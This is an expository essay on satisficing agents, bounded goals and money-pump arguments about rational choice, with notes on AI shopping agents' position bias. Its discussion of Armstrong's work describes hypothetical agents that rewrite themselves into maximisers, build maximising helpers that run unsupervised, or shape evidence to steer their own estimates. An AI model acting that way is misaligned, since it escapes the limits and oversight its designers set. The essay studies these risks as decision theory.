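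In *Reflective stability*, Eliezer Yudkowsky calls a satisficer reflectively consistent because it will approve of building another satisficer. But he says it isn't reflectively stable, because it may also approve of building a maximiser. A paperclip maximiser, by contrast, is stable in its goal because it tries to build only other paperclip maximisers.

By 2015 Armstrong thought the real problem was that a satisficer's behaviour is undefined. Suppose an agent needs an expected utility of 0.5 and can get it by pressing a button that makes one paperclip. The threshold rule allows it to just press the button, but also to turn itself first into a maximiser, or into an agent with a quite different goal that would still press the button. The rule doesn't require the minimal effort people expect of a satisficer, so designers who want that have to specify it separately.

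A satisficer may also accept a plan that includes building a maximising helper. One of Armstrong's readers considered this the real danger, because building a machine that gathers as much of something as possible is often a simple way to get enough of it. The helper may carry on unsupervised after the satisficer has enough. Stopping the agent from altering its own code would not prevent this, and Armstrong agreed that a rule against unleashing a maximiser or anything similar is very tricky to write.

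Armstrong's inequality also assumes a single utility function. A reader objected that an agent may need enough of several things, and that maximising one could ruin another. Armstrong replied by subtracting each minimum from its quantity, taking the smaller result, and requiring its average to be above zero. But this goal is stricter than the original. Suppose a machine can make either 20 paperclips or 20 staples, and the agent needs an average of more than nine of each. Tossing a coin to decide gives ten of each on average, which is enough. But one of the two quantities is always zero, so Armstrong's combined figure is always −9. A maximiser isn't a safe replacement here either. One that maximises paperclips makes no staples, and one that maximises the total is indifferent between tossing the coin and making only paperclips.

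*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) gives an algorithm for goals of this kind. The user specifies a range of acceptable averages for one or more quantities, and the agent has a complete model of a task that must end after finitely many steps. After each event, the algorithm sets a new range for the agent's new situation. It chooses these ranges so that their probability-weighted average stays within the original range.

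Suppose the acceptable averages in the coin case run from 10 to 15. Tails pays nothing, so the average after heads can be anywhere from 20 to 30. The agent achieves this by taking the 40 with a probability between about 29% and 64%, and the 12 otherwise. It meets its goal without maximising anything, and has no reason to rewrite itself. But what it may do after heads depends on what it would have received after tails, the feature of resolute choice that Gustafsson objects to.

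### An agent that a maximiser would overshoot

A maximiser can't do too well for an agent that only needs its expected utility to reach a threshold. Armstrong's *Not all non-maximisers become maximisers* (2017) describes a "doubly bounded satisficer", which tries to keep its expected utility between two bounds, q and r, so a maximiser can do too well for it by exceeding the upper bound.

Suppose a computer draws two random numbers between 0 and 1, shows them to the agent, and gives it a utility equal to the one it picks. The agent wants its utility to average 1/2, within a tiny margin. It can achieve this by picking at random. Always picking the lower number would average 1/3, which is too low. If the agent became a maximiser, it would always pick the higher number and average 2/3, above its target range.

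Armstrong's companion post, *Agents that don't become maximisers*, explains the difference by writing both agents' goals as f(E(U)), a function of expected utility. For the threshold agent, f jumps from 0 to 1 at the threshold and stays at 1, so this agent may always choose as a maximiser of U would. For the doubly bounded agent, f drops back to 0 above the upper bound, so a higher E(U) can be a failure.

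The post also describes a case in which such an agent deliberately makes cyclic choices. There are three actions, with utilities of 0, 5 and 10, and the agent wants its average utility to be between 4 and 6. Someone will remove one action at random, and the agent will choose between the other two. If it decides in advance what to pick from each pair, without randomising, it has eight possible policies. Six of them fit some ranking of the three actions, and their averages are 1.67, 3.33, 6.67 or 8.33, all outside the range. The other two are cyclic. Under one of them, the agent picks 0 over 5, 5 over 10 and 10 over 0, for an average of 5.

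The agent doesn't have to commit itself to cyclic choices here. It can wait, take the 5 whenever it is available, and toss a coin between the 0 and the 10. But if the utilities were 0, 4 and 11, and the average had to be strictly between 4 and 6, the agent would fail whenever only the 0 and the 4 were left. That would give it a reason to rewrite itself beforehand, perhaps as an agent with cyclic choices.

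Armstrong did not propose this as a safe design. An upper bound on the average still permits extreme actions if the agent mixes them with enough inefficiency to stay under the bound. An agent that wants an average of 10 to 15 paperclips could accept a 1.2% chance of a thousand, and the helper that makes the thousand might be as dangerous as any other maximiser.

### Free information it would rather not have

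The agent with the two random numbers may also prefer not to see them. Suppose it knows that, after looking, it would take a number within its margin, or the higher number if neither is within it. Its average would then be about 2/3, whereas if it picks without looking, its average is 1/2. So it declines to look, even though looking takes no resources. Armstrong points out that this happens only if the agent can't rewrite itself first. If it can, it commits itself to ignoring the numbers, so seeing them does no harm.

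Wakker (1988), in *Nonexpected Utility as Aversion of Information*, had already connected this behaviour with Independence. Suppose someone prefers lottery B to lottery A, but prefers a mixture of A and C to the same mixture of B and C. Before choosing a mixture, they can find out for free whether they will get C. If they learn that they won't, they will choose B, so asking amounts to choosing the mixture with B. If they don't ask, they will choose the mixture with A, which they prefer, so they don't ask. Wakker stresses that the person may well want to fix the later choice in advance but cannot.

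Wakker adds that the argument is similar when one of the two preferences is only an indifference, as it is for the threshold agent. But the conclusion then depends on how the agent breaks ties. If it expects to take the 12 after heads, it would rather choose before it learns how the coin landed. If it expects to take the 40, learning how the coin landed first does no harm.

*The value of perfect information in nonlinear utility theory* (1991) softens Wakker's conclusion by showing that perfect information, which removes all uncertainty, never makes an agent worse off if its preferences satisfy a weak dominance axiom. This does not protect the threshold agent. The outcome of the toss is perfect information, and learning it too early can leave the agent with a plan that fails.

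A doubly bounded agent might also seek out evidence simply to bring its expected utility into range, as one reader worried. Armstrong replied that an agent can't expect evidence to move its estimate in a direction of its choosing, but it can influence how far the estimate is likely to move. Suppose it wants its probability for some claim to be between 0.4 and 0.6, and a video would settle the question. If its probability is already in that range, it should avoid the video. If its probability is 0.3, it could have someone unreliable watch the video and describe it vaguely. That might give it a 20% chance of moving to 0.5 and an 80% chance of moving to 0.25, which average out at 0.3.

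### Choosing successors that behave alike

The doubly bounded agent resists becoming a maximiser of U, but Armstrong called the design "highly unstable" and expected that it would usually turn into something else very fast. A theorem in *Reflectively stable consequentialists are expected utility maximisers* may explain why.

The theorem covers agents that choose among lotteries over a finite set of outcomes, and whose choices depend only on which lotteries are available. Such an agent must appoint a successor before it knows which of several situations the successor will face. Sometimes a candidate would produce the same lotteries as the agent itself would. The agent is reflectively stable if, in every such case, its appointment has the same overall result as choosing that candidate. Only expected-utility maximisers meet this condition.

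The proof relies on different sets of candidates presenting the agent with the same list of lotteries. For any agent that isn't a maximiser, there are two such sets in which the candidate that behaves like the agent is in different positions on the list. The agent sees the same list both times, so it makes the same choice, which is wrong for at least one of the sets.

This result is stronger than Armstrong's inequality, but it doesn't rule out limited goals. The utility function in the theorem can have any shape that distinguishes at least some outcomes, including a ceiling or a step, as long as the agent has further utility functions to break ties. The theorem also doesn't cover the agents that Dima and colleagues describe, because those agents' choices depend on a remembered target as well as on the available lotteries.

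### Goals with nothing to convert

Armstrong's argument requires an agent that evaluates outcomes with one function and stops caring once the average of that function is high enough. The threshold rule and the capped expectation both fit this description. Before the toss, the capped-expectation agent scores the plan to take the 12 at 6 and the plan to take the 40 at 10, but after heads it scores both at 10. An agent that applies the same threshold once, to whole policies, has no need to rewrite itself, because it will carry out the policy it picked.

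Agents whose utility has a ceiling or a step already maximise expected utility. If Sally's utility stopped rising at nine paperclips, she would average a utility of 8.5 whether she took the nine or held out for the ten, so she would gain nothing by becoming a different agent. Converting can also leave an agent worse off by its present standard. If the agent with a ceiling at ten turned itself into a paperclip maximiser, it would give up a sure nine paperclips for an even chance of a hundred or none.

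One of Armstrong's critics thought any reasonable model of a satisficer should put the limit inside the utility function in this way. The critic said Armstrong's approach was like modelling an honest man as someone who wants as much money as possible and obeys the law, but can switch the law off whenever he likes. Armstrong replied that they agreed on the facts and disagreed only about which agent to call a satisficer.

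The worry about helpers applies to a goal with a ceiling only when the agent values its best options equally. If an agent with a ceiling of ten paperclips can get either ten or a thousand for certain, it is indifferent between choosing for itself and leaving the choice to an uncapped maximiser.

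## Taking the first acceptable option

The threshold rule doesn't determine which acceptable option an agent takes. Under Simon's search rule, the agent looks at options one at a time and takes the first that is good enough. Its choice therefore depends on the order in which it sees them, and someone else may control that order.

### A ranking for a fixed order

Osborne and Rubinstein (2023), in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, describe an employer who has a measure of quality and an aspiration level, and who interviews candidates in alphabetical order.

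1. Interview the next candidate.
2. If the candidate's quality is at or above the aspiration level, hire them and stop.
3. If nobody is left to interview, hire the last candidate.

The third step makes sense if the earlier candidates have found other jobs by then. An employer who can call people back might hire the best of them instead.

If the order and the level never change, the employer's choices look like those of someone maximising a ranking. For example, let an agent with a level of 10 inspect four options alphabetically: A yields 8 paperclips, B yields 6, C yields 12 and D yields 20. Osborne and Rubinstein's method is to list the acceptable options in the order of inspection, followed by the unacceptable ones in reverse order:

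C (12) ≻ D (20) ≻ B (6) ≻ A (8).

The agent always takes the available option that comes first in this ranking. If C is available, it stops there and never sees D. If only A and B are available, it rejects A, then rejects B, and is left with B. If it could go back and take the better of the two, A and B would swap places in the ranking.

Preferring 12 paperclips to 20 would be odd, but the agent's choices are consistent. Removing options it didn't choose never changes what it does choose. Osborne and Rubinstein call this condition property α and show how to money-pump someone who violates it. If a person picks X from a long menu but Y from a shorter version that still contains X, an exploiter can alternate between the two menus and charge for every swap. An agent that considers options in a fixed order and has a fixed level for what it accepts can't be exploited this way.

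But ranking sure outcomes does not make the agent an expected-utility maximiser. Suppose it also inspects lotteries and accepts any that average at least 10 paperclips. It takes 12 paperclips over 5 whichever it inspects first. It might then face two lotteries, one with an even chance of 5 or 100 paperclips and the other with an even chance of 12 or 100. Both are acceptable, so it takes the first it inspects, which may be the one with the 5. If so, its preference has reversed, which never happens with the two-class threshold agent. Gustafsson's pump for the weak version of Independence can then work if the agent minds paying and would still inspect the lottery with the 5 first after a small payment had made it worse.

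### When the order changes

Economic models usually assume that people choose from a set. Rubinstein and Salant (2006), in *A model of choice from lists*, also let the choice depend on the order of the options. Suppose an agent takes the first option worth at least 10. If it meets options worth 10, 15 and 20 in that order, it takes the 10, but in the opposite order it takes the 20, so no strict ranking fits both choices.

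If we split a list in two, and a satisficer chooses from each part and then between the two winners in their original order, it ends up with the same option as it would from the whole list. Rubinstein and Salant prove that any agent whose choices have this property maximises a ranking that may contain ties. Within each group of tied options, the agent either always takes the first or always takes the last.

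The satisficer ranks options in two groups, acceptable and unacceptable, which are the threshold agent's two classes. It breaks ties by taking the first acceptable option or, if there are none, the last unacceptable one. On this interpretation, taking the 10 when it comes before the 20 doesn't express a preference for the 10, and the reversal leaves the agent no worse off by its own ranking. Simon's house seller is different, because a seller who accepts $16,000 would still rather have had $25,000.

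### What control of the order is worth

Suppose the agent does prefer 20 to 15 and 15 to 10, but takes the first option worth at least 10. Someone who wants it to have as little as possible will show it the 10 first, leaving it with 10 less than the best option. If it saw the 15 first, it would end up with only 5 less. As long as some option is acceptable, the agent never ends up with less than 10, so the most it can lose is the difference between the best option and the lowest value it accepts.

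If offers continue after the agent has accepted something, the result also depends on when it will trade away what it holds. Under one version of the rule, the agent trades its holding for any acceptable offer, while under another it keeps an acceptable holding and ignores later offers. Suppose there are two agents, one following each version, and both start with nothing.

| Order of offers | Agent that trades | Agent that keeps |
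|---|---|---|
| 10, 15, 20 | Ends with 20 | Ends with 10 |
| 20, 15, 10 | Ends with 10 | Ends with 20 |

Each version does badly with one of the orders. An exploiter can take 10 from the trading agent after it gets the 20. The keeping agent gives up nothing it already has but turns down a free improvement from 10 to 20.

Fees can remove the limit on the trading agent's loss. An exploiter could swap the agent's 15 paperclips for 20 and back again, charging a dollar each time. If the agent checks only the number of paperclips in each offer, it will pay until it runs out of money. It can prevent this by refusing any swap that would take the total value of its paperclips and remaining money below its level of 10.

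Losses also add up over separate decisions. If the agent makes a hundred purchases and the seller shows it the 10 paperclips first each time, it gets 10 fewer than it could have on every purchase and ends up with 1,000 instead of 2,000. This matters only if the agent has a use for the extra paperclips. If it needs only 10 in total, it has enough after the first purchase.

### When stopping early is the best policy

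In these examples the agent can inspect options without using time or other resources. If inspection does use them, taking an acceptable option early may be better than looking for the best one.

Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, imagines a searcher called Pandora with a number of closed boxes. She knows the probabilities of the rewards in each box, but has to pay to see which reward it contains. She can stop at any time and keep the best reward she has found. Each box has a reservation price, z, which is the reward in hand at which she would be indifferent between stopping and opening just that box. If there is no delay, z satisfies

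c = Σ P(x)·max(x − z, 0),

where c is the cost of opening the box and P(x) is the probability that it contains x. The right-hand side is the average improvement over z. If all the boxes are alike, Pandora's best policy is to keep opening them until she finds a reward above z. This is Simon's rule, with the level calculated from the costs and probabilities.

Suppose there are plenty of boxes, each equally likely to contain 10, 15 or 20, and that opening one costs 3. The reservation price is 13, because the average improvement on 13 from opening another box is (0 + 2 + 7)/3 = 3, which equals the cost. Pandora therefore rejects a 10 and accepts a 15 or a 20. Each box has a two-in-three chance of being acceptable, so on average she opens 1.5 boxes, pays 4.5 and finds a reward of 17.5, for a net gain of 13. Taking the first reward she finds would give her 12 on average, and holding out for a 20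 would give her 11.

If a box costs 1 to open, the reservation price rises to 17 and she holds out for a 20. If it costs 6, the price falls to 9 and she takes whatever is in the first box.

Pandora maximises the expected value of her reward minus her search costs, so the usual money pumps don't work on her. But her goal isn't limited. If she has a reward worth 10 and someone offers her one worth 20, she takes it. The search-cost argument therefore justifies stopping early, but not limiting what the agent wants. An AI system with almost no search costs would hold out for an option close to the best.

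When the boxes differ, Pandora should first open the one with the highest reservation price, which is not always the one with the highest expected value. In Weitzman's example, an organisation can pursue two research projects but use the results of only one. Alpha costs 15, takes one period, and will save 100 or 55 with equal probability. Omega costs 20, takes two periods, and has a 20% chance of saving 240 but otherwise saves nothing. With interest at 10% per period, alpha alone is worth 55.5 and omega alone is worth 19.7. Yet starting with omega gives an expected value of 56.3, compared with 55.9 for starting with alpha. If omega succeeds, the organisation doesn't need alpha. If it starts with alpha and saves only 55, it should pay for omega as well.

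An employer who interviews in alphabetical order may therefore lose something even if nobody is trying to exploit the order. Weitzman's rule assumes that the searcher must open a box before taking it. Doval (2017), in *Whether or not to open Pandora's box*, shows that the best order and stopping rule can change without that assumption. Pandora also has to be right about the probabilities. An exploiter who secretly put a 10 in every box could collect 3 from her repeatedly until she became suspicious. Gustafsson would not count this against her preferences, because the exploiter knows something she doesn't.

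Finding the best policy takes effort too. Hansson and Mayer (1988), in *The Optimality of Satisficing Solutions*, compare two colonels planning a battle. One needs three days to produce a brilliant plan, and the other needs less than three hours to produce a riskier one. If time matters enough, the general should choose the quick colonel. Hansson and Mayer argue that once computing time counts as part of a solution's quality, no search algorithm can guarantee the best solution. An algorithm has to examine alternatives to be sure that nothing better exists, and the time this takes makes its solution worse than the same solution found without checking.

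### Adding up sums for money

Caplin, Dean and Martin (2011), in *Search and Satisficing*, tested Simon's rule in a laboratory. Each option was an amount of money written in words as a series of additions and subtractions, so students had to calculate its value. A screen showed 10, 20 or 40 options, each with three or seven operations.

In the ordinary version of the task, 22 students made 657 choices. They missed the best option almost 38% of the time and lost an average of $3.12 per round. With 40 options of seven operations each, they missed it 65% of the time and lost an average of $7.12.

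These results alone can't show that the students were satisficing. Caplin and colleagues point out that the satisficing model can be tested on final choices only if the order of search never changes. Otherwise, any choice fits the model, since the chosen option might have been the first acceptable one the person saw.

Caplin and colleagues therefore ran a second version that recorded how 76 students changed their minds. The students could switch options at any time, and their pay depended on the option they had selected at a random moment within two minutes, so they had a reason to switch whenever they found a better one. Caplin and colleagues classed 68 of the students as searching one option at a time, because these students usually switched to something more valuable. They then estimated the level of value at which these students stopped searching.

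| Options on screen | Three operations | Seven operations |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $9.54 | $6.36 |
| 20 | $11.18 | $9.95 |
| 40 | $15.54 | $10.84 |

A rule with a fixed acceptable level for each type of screen correctly described 78% to 90% of decisions to stop or continue, compared with 50% for random decisions. An alternative model, in which students examined every option but made arithmetic mistakes, predicted that they would miss the best option on the hardest screens 44% of the time, but they missed it 81% of the time.

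The students didn't follow the optimal policy exactly. Their levels were lower for harder sums, as they should be when checking an option takes more effort. But their levels also rose with the number of options, which in theory should make no difference. In the second version, later discoveries were less likely to affect the students' pay, so the optimal level fell over time. Caplin and colleagues found little evidence that the students lowered theirs. The researchers suggest that people may use satisficing as a rule of thumb that works fairly well in many situations.

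About half of the students in the second version searched from top to bottom, and they did worse when the best option was near the bottom. Someone who wanted to pay them less could have put the best option there. The students presumably all preferred more money to less, so the experiment is evidence for Simon's account of people with limited time and attention, but it doesn't show that they wanted only a certain amount.

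*Search Dynamics in Consumer Choice under Time Pressure* (Reutskaja, Nagel and colleagues, 2011) reports a similar but less clear-cut result from an eye-tracking experiment. People chose well among the items they had looked at, and their rule for when to stop looking combined features of satisficing and optimal search. They also looked at some parts of the display more often than others, which biased their choices.

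### AI agents that take the first offer

In a simulated market described in *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), AI agents shopped for customers, trying to find a restaurant or contractor that met all of a customer's requirements at the lowest price. The agents accepted the first proposal 60% to 100% of the time and hardly ever accepted the third, so businesses could gain more by replying quickly than by improving their offers. *Magentic Marketplace* interprets the agents' behavior as satisficing with the first acceptable offer.

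Longer lists of search results also made outcomes worse. In one restaurant market, increasing the number of results from three to 100 reduced the total benefit to customers by 4.3% when GPT-4o did the shopping and by 65.4% when Claude Sonnet 4 did. *Magentic Marketplace* suggests that agents with more results may contact more unsuitable businesses and then accept a poor offer because it arrives early.

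An agent with no standards would also take the first offer. Dean (2017), in *Testing the Satisficing Model Using Web Browsing Data*, describes two predictions that help distinguish a satisficer from such an agent. A satisficer chooses the last item it looked at, unless it has looked at all of them. It is also less likely to keep searching when the best item it has seen is more valuable. An agent that takes whatever comes first fits the first prediction but not the second.

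In *PriceBench*, Kireyev (2026) found some models that behave like this. He gave 28 language models thousands of choices between hotels and presented each choice again with the order reversed. Five small models picked the hotel listed first between 88% and 100% of the time, almost regardless of price or quality. Whoever controls the listings controls nearly all of these models' bookings, and because the models have no aspiration level, nothing limits how bad the first hotel can be. The other 23 models' choices depended more on the hotels themselves. Position can still affect the choices of models that compare products. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) found large position effects among AI shoppers, but they differed from model to model, so a seller would need to know which model was shopping to choose the most profitable order.

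## Treating acceptable options as incomparable

A satisficer that takes the first acceptable option may have no view on how it compares with the other acceptable options, rather than thinking they are equally good. Suppose you find two flats that are good enough, one quiet and one sunny, and you prefer neither. If you were indifferent between them, an extra $100 with the sunny flat would make you prefer it. But suppose you still have no preference even with the $100. Philosophers call this a preferential gap, and it violates Completeness.

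Bales, Cohen and Handfield, in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, call incomplete preferences ubiquitous in ordinary life and complain that the standard theory offers no guidance to people who have them. Mandler (2025), in *Incomplete Preferences, Global and Local*, attributes some gaps in people's preferences to their regarding several utility functions as reasonable ways to decide. If one function ranks the quiet flat much higher and another ranks the sunny one much higher, a $100 difference won't change either ranking.

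Stopping a search early doesn't create a gap in your preferences. Gustafsson takes a preference to be a disposition to rank two options if you compared them, much as a calculator can add numbers nobody has yet typed in. Simon's house seller, who accepts an offer without seeing the later ones, may therefore have complete preferences. You have a gap between two options only if you would still have no ranking of them after comparing them.

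### Out of the quiet flat and back again

Say you have the quiet flat, A. Call the sunny flat B, and let A⁻ be the quiet flat with $100 less in your bank account. You prefer A to A⁻, but you have a gap between B and each of them. An exploiter announces that you may swap A for B, and may then swap B for A⁻. Neither swap goes against your preferences, so you might accept both and end up back in the quiet flat with $100 less.

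This pump is non-forcing because you could just as well keep the sunny flat. The exploiter would then have swapped one flat for another and earned nothing.

Gustafsson argues that you shouldn't accept even the first swap, because it's irrational to end up with A⁻ when you could have kept A. He holds that if a series of choices is irrational, and your beliefs and preferences are rational, then at least one of the choices must be irrational. The second choice isn't, because A is no longer available by then and only the options still available matter, so the first must be. He also holds that whether a choice is rational can't depend on what you actually do later, so the first swap is irrational even if you go on to keep B.

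The resulting rule of caution is not to give up an option for a choice between a soured version of it and something you don't prefer to it. This protects you from the simple money pump, but Gustafsson uses the same rule to build a forcing money pump.

### Paying out of caution

Suppose that even $200 wouldn't settle your choice between the flats. You have the quiet one, and the exploiter announces four offers. Accepting any of them ends the series.

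1. Pay $100 and keep the quiet flat.
2. If you refuse that, pay $200 and keep the quiet flat.
3. If you refuse that too, swap it for the sunny flat for free.
4. If you refuse all of these, swap it for the sunny flat and pay $100.

If you refuse all four offers, you keep the quiet flat for free. But at the last offer, you have a gap between the quiet flat and the sunny flat minus $100, so you might take either. If you refuse offer 3, then, you risk paying $100 for a sunny flat you could have had for free, and you can't end up with anything you prefer to the free sunny flat, so a cautious person accepts offer 3.

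That makes offer 2 a choice between the quiet flat minus $200 and the sunny flat for free. These are also incomparable, so again you might take either. Refusing offer 1 risks paying $200 rather than $100 to keep the quiet flat, and it can't lead to anything you prefer to the quiet flat minus $100. So you accept offer 1 and pay $100 to keep a flat you could have kept for free.

Gustafsson calls this the Precaution Money Pump. If small differences in money never close the gap, the exploiter can put a long series of such offers behind a much larger initial demand. The pump needs several premises that the Upfront Money Pump did not:

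- If a gap survives a small loss on one side, it also survives some small loss on the other.
- It is irrational to end up with a soured version of something you could have chosen earlier.
- An irrational series of choices contains an irrational choice, unless your beliefs or preferences are already at fault.
- Whether a choice is rational doesn't depend on what you will in fact do later.

The last three support the rule of caution, so anyone who finds that rule obvious can assume it directly.

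The rule is least convincing when you know how you will break ties. Suppose you always stay where you are unless you prefer to move. You can then refuse all four offers, confident that you will keep the quiet flat. Gustafsson answers that his argument assumes nothing about your beliefs, so it applies even if you are certain what you will do. But this is a reason to doubt its premises. If you were reasonably certain you would stay put and then didn't, you predicted badly, but it isn't clear that you chose irrationally.

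### Indifference that ignores a dollar

The same pump can work on people who say they are indifferent. In an example Gustafsson discusses, someone is indifferent between free trips to Austin and Boston, and remains indifferent if the Boston trip costs $1, although they would rather not pay the dollar. He points out that such indifference, like a gap, persists despite small losses and is open to a variant of the Precaution Money Pump.

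Whether this affects the threshold rule depends on how the agent values money. The two-class agent has no use for money once it meets its threshold, so it loses nothing it values to the pump.

The agent might prefer to keep its money when the number of paperclips is the same, but ignore a few dollars when the numbers differ. It would then prefer 12 paperclips with $100 to 12 with $99, and be indifferent between either of these and 40 with $100. The four offers can be restated with the 12 paperclips in place of the quiet flat, the 40 in place of the sunny flat, and $1 in place of each $100. Under the rule of caution, the agent would pay $1 at the first offer.

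These preferences violate Transitivity. The designers can avoid that by saying the agent has no view on how 12 and 40 compare, but then its preferences violate Completeness and the pump still works. They also still violate Independence, because mixing two lotteries with a third can remove a preference between them. An agent that always takes the acceptable option with more money escapes this variant, because a difference of one dollar is enough to determine its choice between 12 and 40.

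### Thornley's policy

The philosopher Elliott Thornley argued in 2023 that no theorem shows that agents must either maximise expected utility or pursue dominated strategies. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem isn't about losses, and Dutch book arguments constrain only beliefs. The complete class theorem, from statistics, comes closer. Under its conditions, a policy is undominated exactly when it maximises expected utility for some assignment of positive probabilities to the possible circumstances. But the theorem assumes complete preferences over outcomes, so it can't show that agents must have them.

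That leaves money-pump arguments for Completeness, which depend on how the agent chooses when it has a gap. Thornley proposes a policy of never choosing an option you consider strictly worse than one you have already turned down. In the simple pump, you turned down A when you took B, so you refuse A⁻ and keep the sunny flat.

The policy also works in the Precaution Money Pump.

| Offer | What you have already turned down | What the policy allows |
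|---|---|---|
| 1. Quiet flat, pay $100 | Nothing | Accepting or refusing |
| 2. Quiet flat, pay $200 | Quiet flat for $100 | Only refusing |
| 3. Sunny flat for free | Quiet flat for $100 or $200 | Accepting or refusing |
| 4. Sunny flat, pay $100 | All of the above, including the free sunny flat | Only refusing |

If you refuse the first offer, you end up with one of the flats and pay nothing. The policy doesn't forbid paying the $100 at the start. But paying could leave you with something worse than the free quiet flat and can't get you anything you prefer to either flat, so caution is a reason to refuse. The reasoning that led you to pay depended on the possibility that you would later accept offer 2 or offer 4, and the policy rules that out.

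Thornley shows that the policy never makes you act against a preference, provided you know the whole series of choices, look ahead and have transitive strict preferences. If it did, it would have to forbid some option B, because B is worse than an option A you turned down, and leave you with C, which is worse than B. By transitivity, C would also be worse than A. Everything you could still reach would then be worse than A, so you wouldn't have turned A down if you had looked ahead.

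The proof no longer applies if later options surprise you. A reader of the forum essay *Let's look for coherence theorems* gives the example of someone who turns down a first suitor, then refuses every later one because each is worse than the first. If staying single is even worse than accepting one of them, the policy forbids every remaining option.

### A rule for whole plans

Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) gives a formal version that compares plans, so it applies to more than simple series of swaps. Under this rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, you first narrow your choice to the plans that are acceptable given your present preferences. You then avoid any of these that are worse than another plan you could have chosen earlier. Past options affect only the choice among acceptable plans, so the rule never requires you to act against your present preferences.

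Petersen proves that when no chance events are involved, an agent following the rule never ends up with an outcome it considers worse than another it could have had. This holds for both forcing and non-forcing money pumps. The proof requires only that the agent's preferences contain no cycle that includes a strict preference, which is a weaker condition than full transitivity.

The result extends to plans that involve chance. An agent that picks the plan it likes at each point is safe if the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. An agent that also predicts its own later choices doesn't need this condition. However, Petersen shows that an agent with preference gaps can still miss a sure gain if it uses backward induction without the tie-breaker.

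*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that rational agents need not maximise expected utility, citing this work and Thornley's. It suggests building AI tools whose preferences are locally coherent but don't fit any single utility function.

### A reason that no longer applies

Both rules require memory and make your choices depend on your history. Suppose two people with the same tastes each have the quiet flat and can swap it for the sunny one for $100. One turned down a free swap an hour ago, so under Thornley's policy that person must refuse. The other was never offered a free swap and may accept.

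Gustafsson objects to the closely related approach of keeping to a plan unless you prefer to depart from it. He sees nothing irrational in departing from the plan when you have no preference between departing and keeping to it. Your only reason for ruling out the sunny flat minus $100 was that you could have had the same flat without paying the $100. By offer 4 you no longer can, so the missed chance is a sunk cost. Accepting offer 4 therefore isn't irrational, and the first step of the Precaution Money Pump requires only that.

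This reply, like Gustafsson's replies to resolute choice, concerns what is rational, whereas Thornley's claim is about how capable agents may behave. An agent that reliably follows his policy keeps its money whether or not rationality requires the policy. The agent also loses nothing here by basing its choice on what happened earlier, since it has no preference between the remaining options and would otherwise have to pick arbitrarily.

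### What the missing theorem would have to prove

Some of Thornley's critics objected to how he used the term "coherence theorem". They use it for any proof that an agent which avoids a certain kind of mistake is consistent in a certain way, which includes von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. Thornley replied that such theorems exist but don't show, as people conclude from them, that an agent which doesn't maximise expected utility is liable to pursue dominated strategies.

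*Let's look for coherence theorems* tests a precise version of that conclusion. One strategy dominates another if it does at least as well in every possible case and better in some. The conjecture is that a strategy is dominated if it doesn't maximise expected utility under any choice of probabilities and of utilities that fit the agent's ranking.

The essay gives a counterexample. Someone has hidden a whole number. You may name a number or refuse to play. You lose if you name the hidden number and win if you name any other. Winning is better than not playing, which is better than losing. Refusing is undominated, because whichever number you name might be the hidden one.

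But refusing never maximises expected utility. Suppose winning would add G to your utility and losing would subtract L. Probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so at least one of the infinitely many numbers must have a probability below G/(G + L). Naming that number has a positive expected gain, so an expected-utility maximiser would play.

The player's preferences have no gaps, so the counterexample supports Thornley's general claim but not incomplete preferences in particular. It also requires infinitely many numbers. According to the essay, the conjecture follows from the complete class theorem for games decided by a single choice, but the essay leaves open whether it holds for longer games with a fixed limit on turns. One reader objected that it is still wrong to refuse every bet that could lose, however good the odds. That may be so, but domination is too weak a standard to establish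 it.

### Gambles between incomparable things

An agent with gaps in its preferences can also pass up money in a single choice. Suppose you have no preference between a quiet flat and a sunny one, and adding $100 to either wouldn't make you prefer it. One gamble gives you the quiet flat on heads and the sunny flat on tails, plus $100 either way. Another gives you the sunny flat on heads and the quiet flat on tails, without the $100. However the coin lands, you don't prefer the first gamble's result to the second's, so it may seem reasonable to take the second.

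But the first gamble offers the same chance of each flat, plus an extra $100. Francis and Gustafsson (2025) argue in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* that you must prefer it, on the principle that a gamble is better if it offers outcomes you prefer with the same probabilities. This principle doesn't require complete preferences. Someone torn between several utility functions can prefer a gamble whenever it has higher expected utility under all of them, and the extra $100 raises expected utility under every function that assigns more utility to more money.

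In *Of marbles and matchsticks*, Lederman presents a further puzzle about choice under uncertainty for people who care about several things and find some options incomparable. He develops a new theory for such people, but also asks whether the puzzle shows that rationality requires complete preferences.

### Gaining by closing the gaps

John Wentworth and David Lorell argue that incomplete preferences lead to dominated strategies because an agent with such preferences can gain by completing them. Wentworth thinks of this agent as a group of subagents with different preferences, which may all do better by trading with one another.

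Suppose an agent has 20 paperclips and 20 staples. It prefers one lottery to another only if the first gives it at least as many of both on average, and more of at least one. A coin toss will decide which swap it is offered. On heads, it can swap one paperclip for ten staples, and on tails, one staple for ten paperclips. Once the coin has landed, accepting and refusing are incomparable for the agent, because each leaves it with more of one item and fewer of the other. If it keeps what it has whenever its options are incomparable, it refuses either swap and ends up with 20 of each. If it had committed before the toss to accepting either swap, it would have averaged 24.5 of each.

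| Plan | Average paperclips | Average staples |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse both swaps | 20 | 20 |
| Accept only on heads | 19.5 | 25 |
| Accept only on tails | 25 | 19.5 |
| Accept both swaps | 24.5 | 24.5 |

Refusing both is dominated, so always staying put isn't safe. Petersen's rule excludes that plan from the start and leaves the other three. The agent has no preference among them, so it can avoid the loss without completing its preferences.

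Each of the three also fits an agent with a fixed exchange rate. For example, an agent that values a paperclip and a staple equally accepts both swaps, while one that values a staple at more than ten paperclips accepts only on heads. In a comment on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Wentworth objected that an agent that picks a plan and keeps to it will behave from then on as if its preferences were complete, so the rule would only move the completion to the start.

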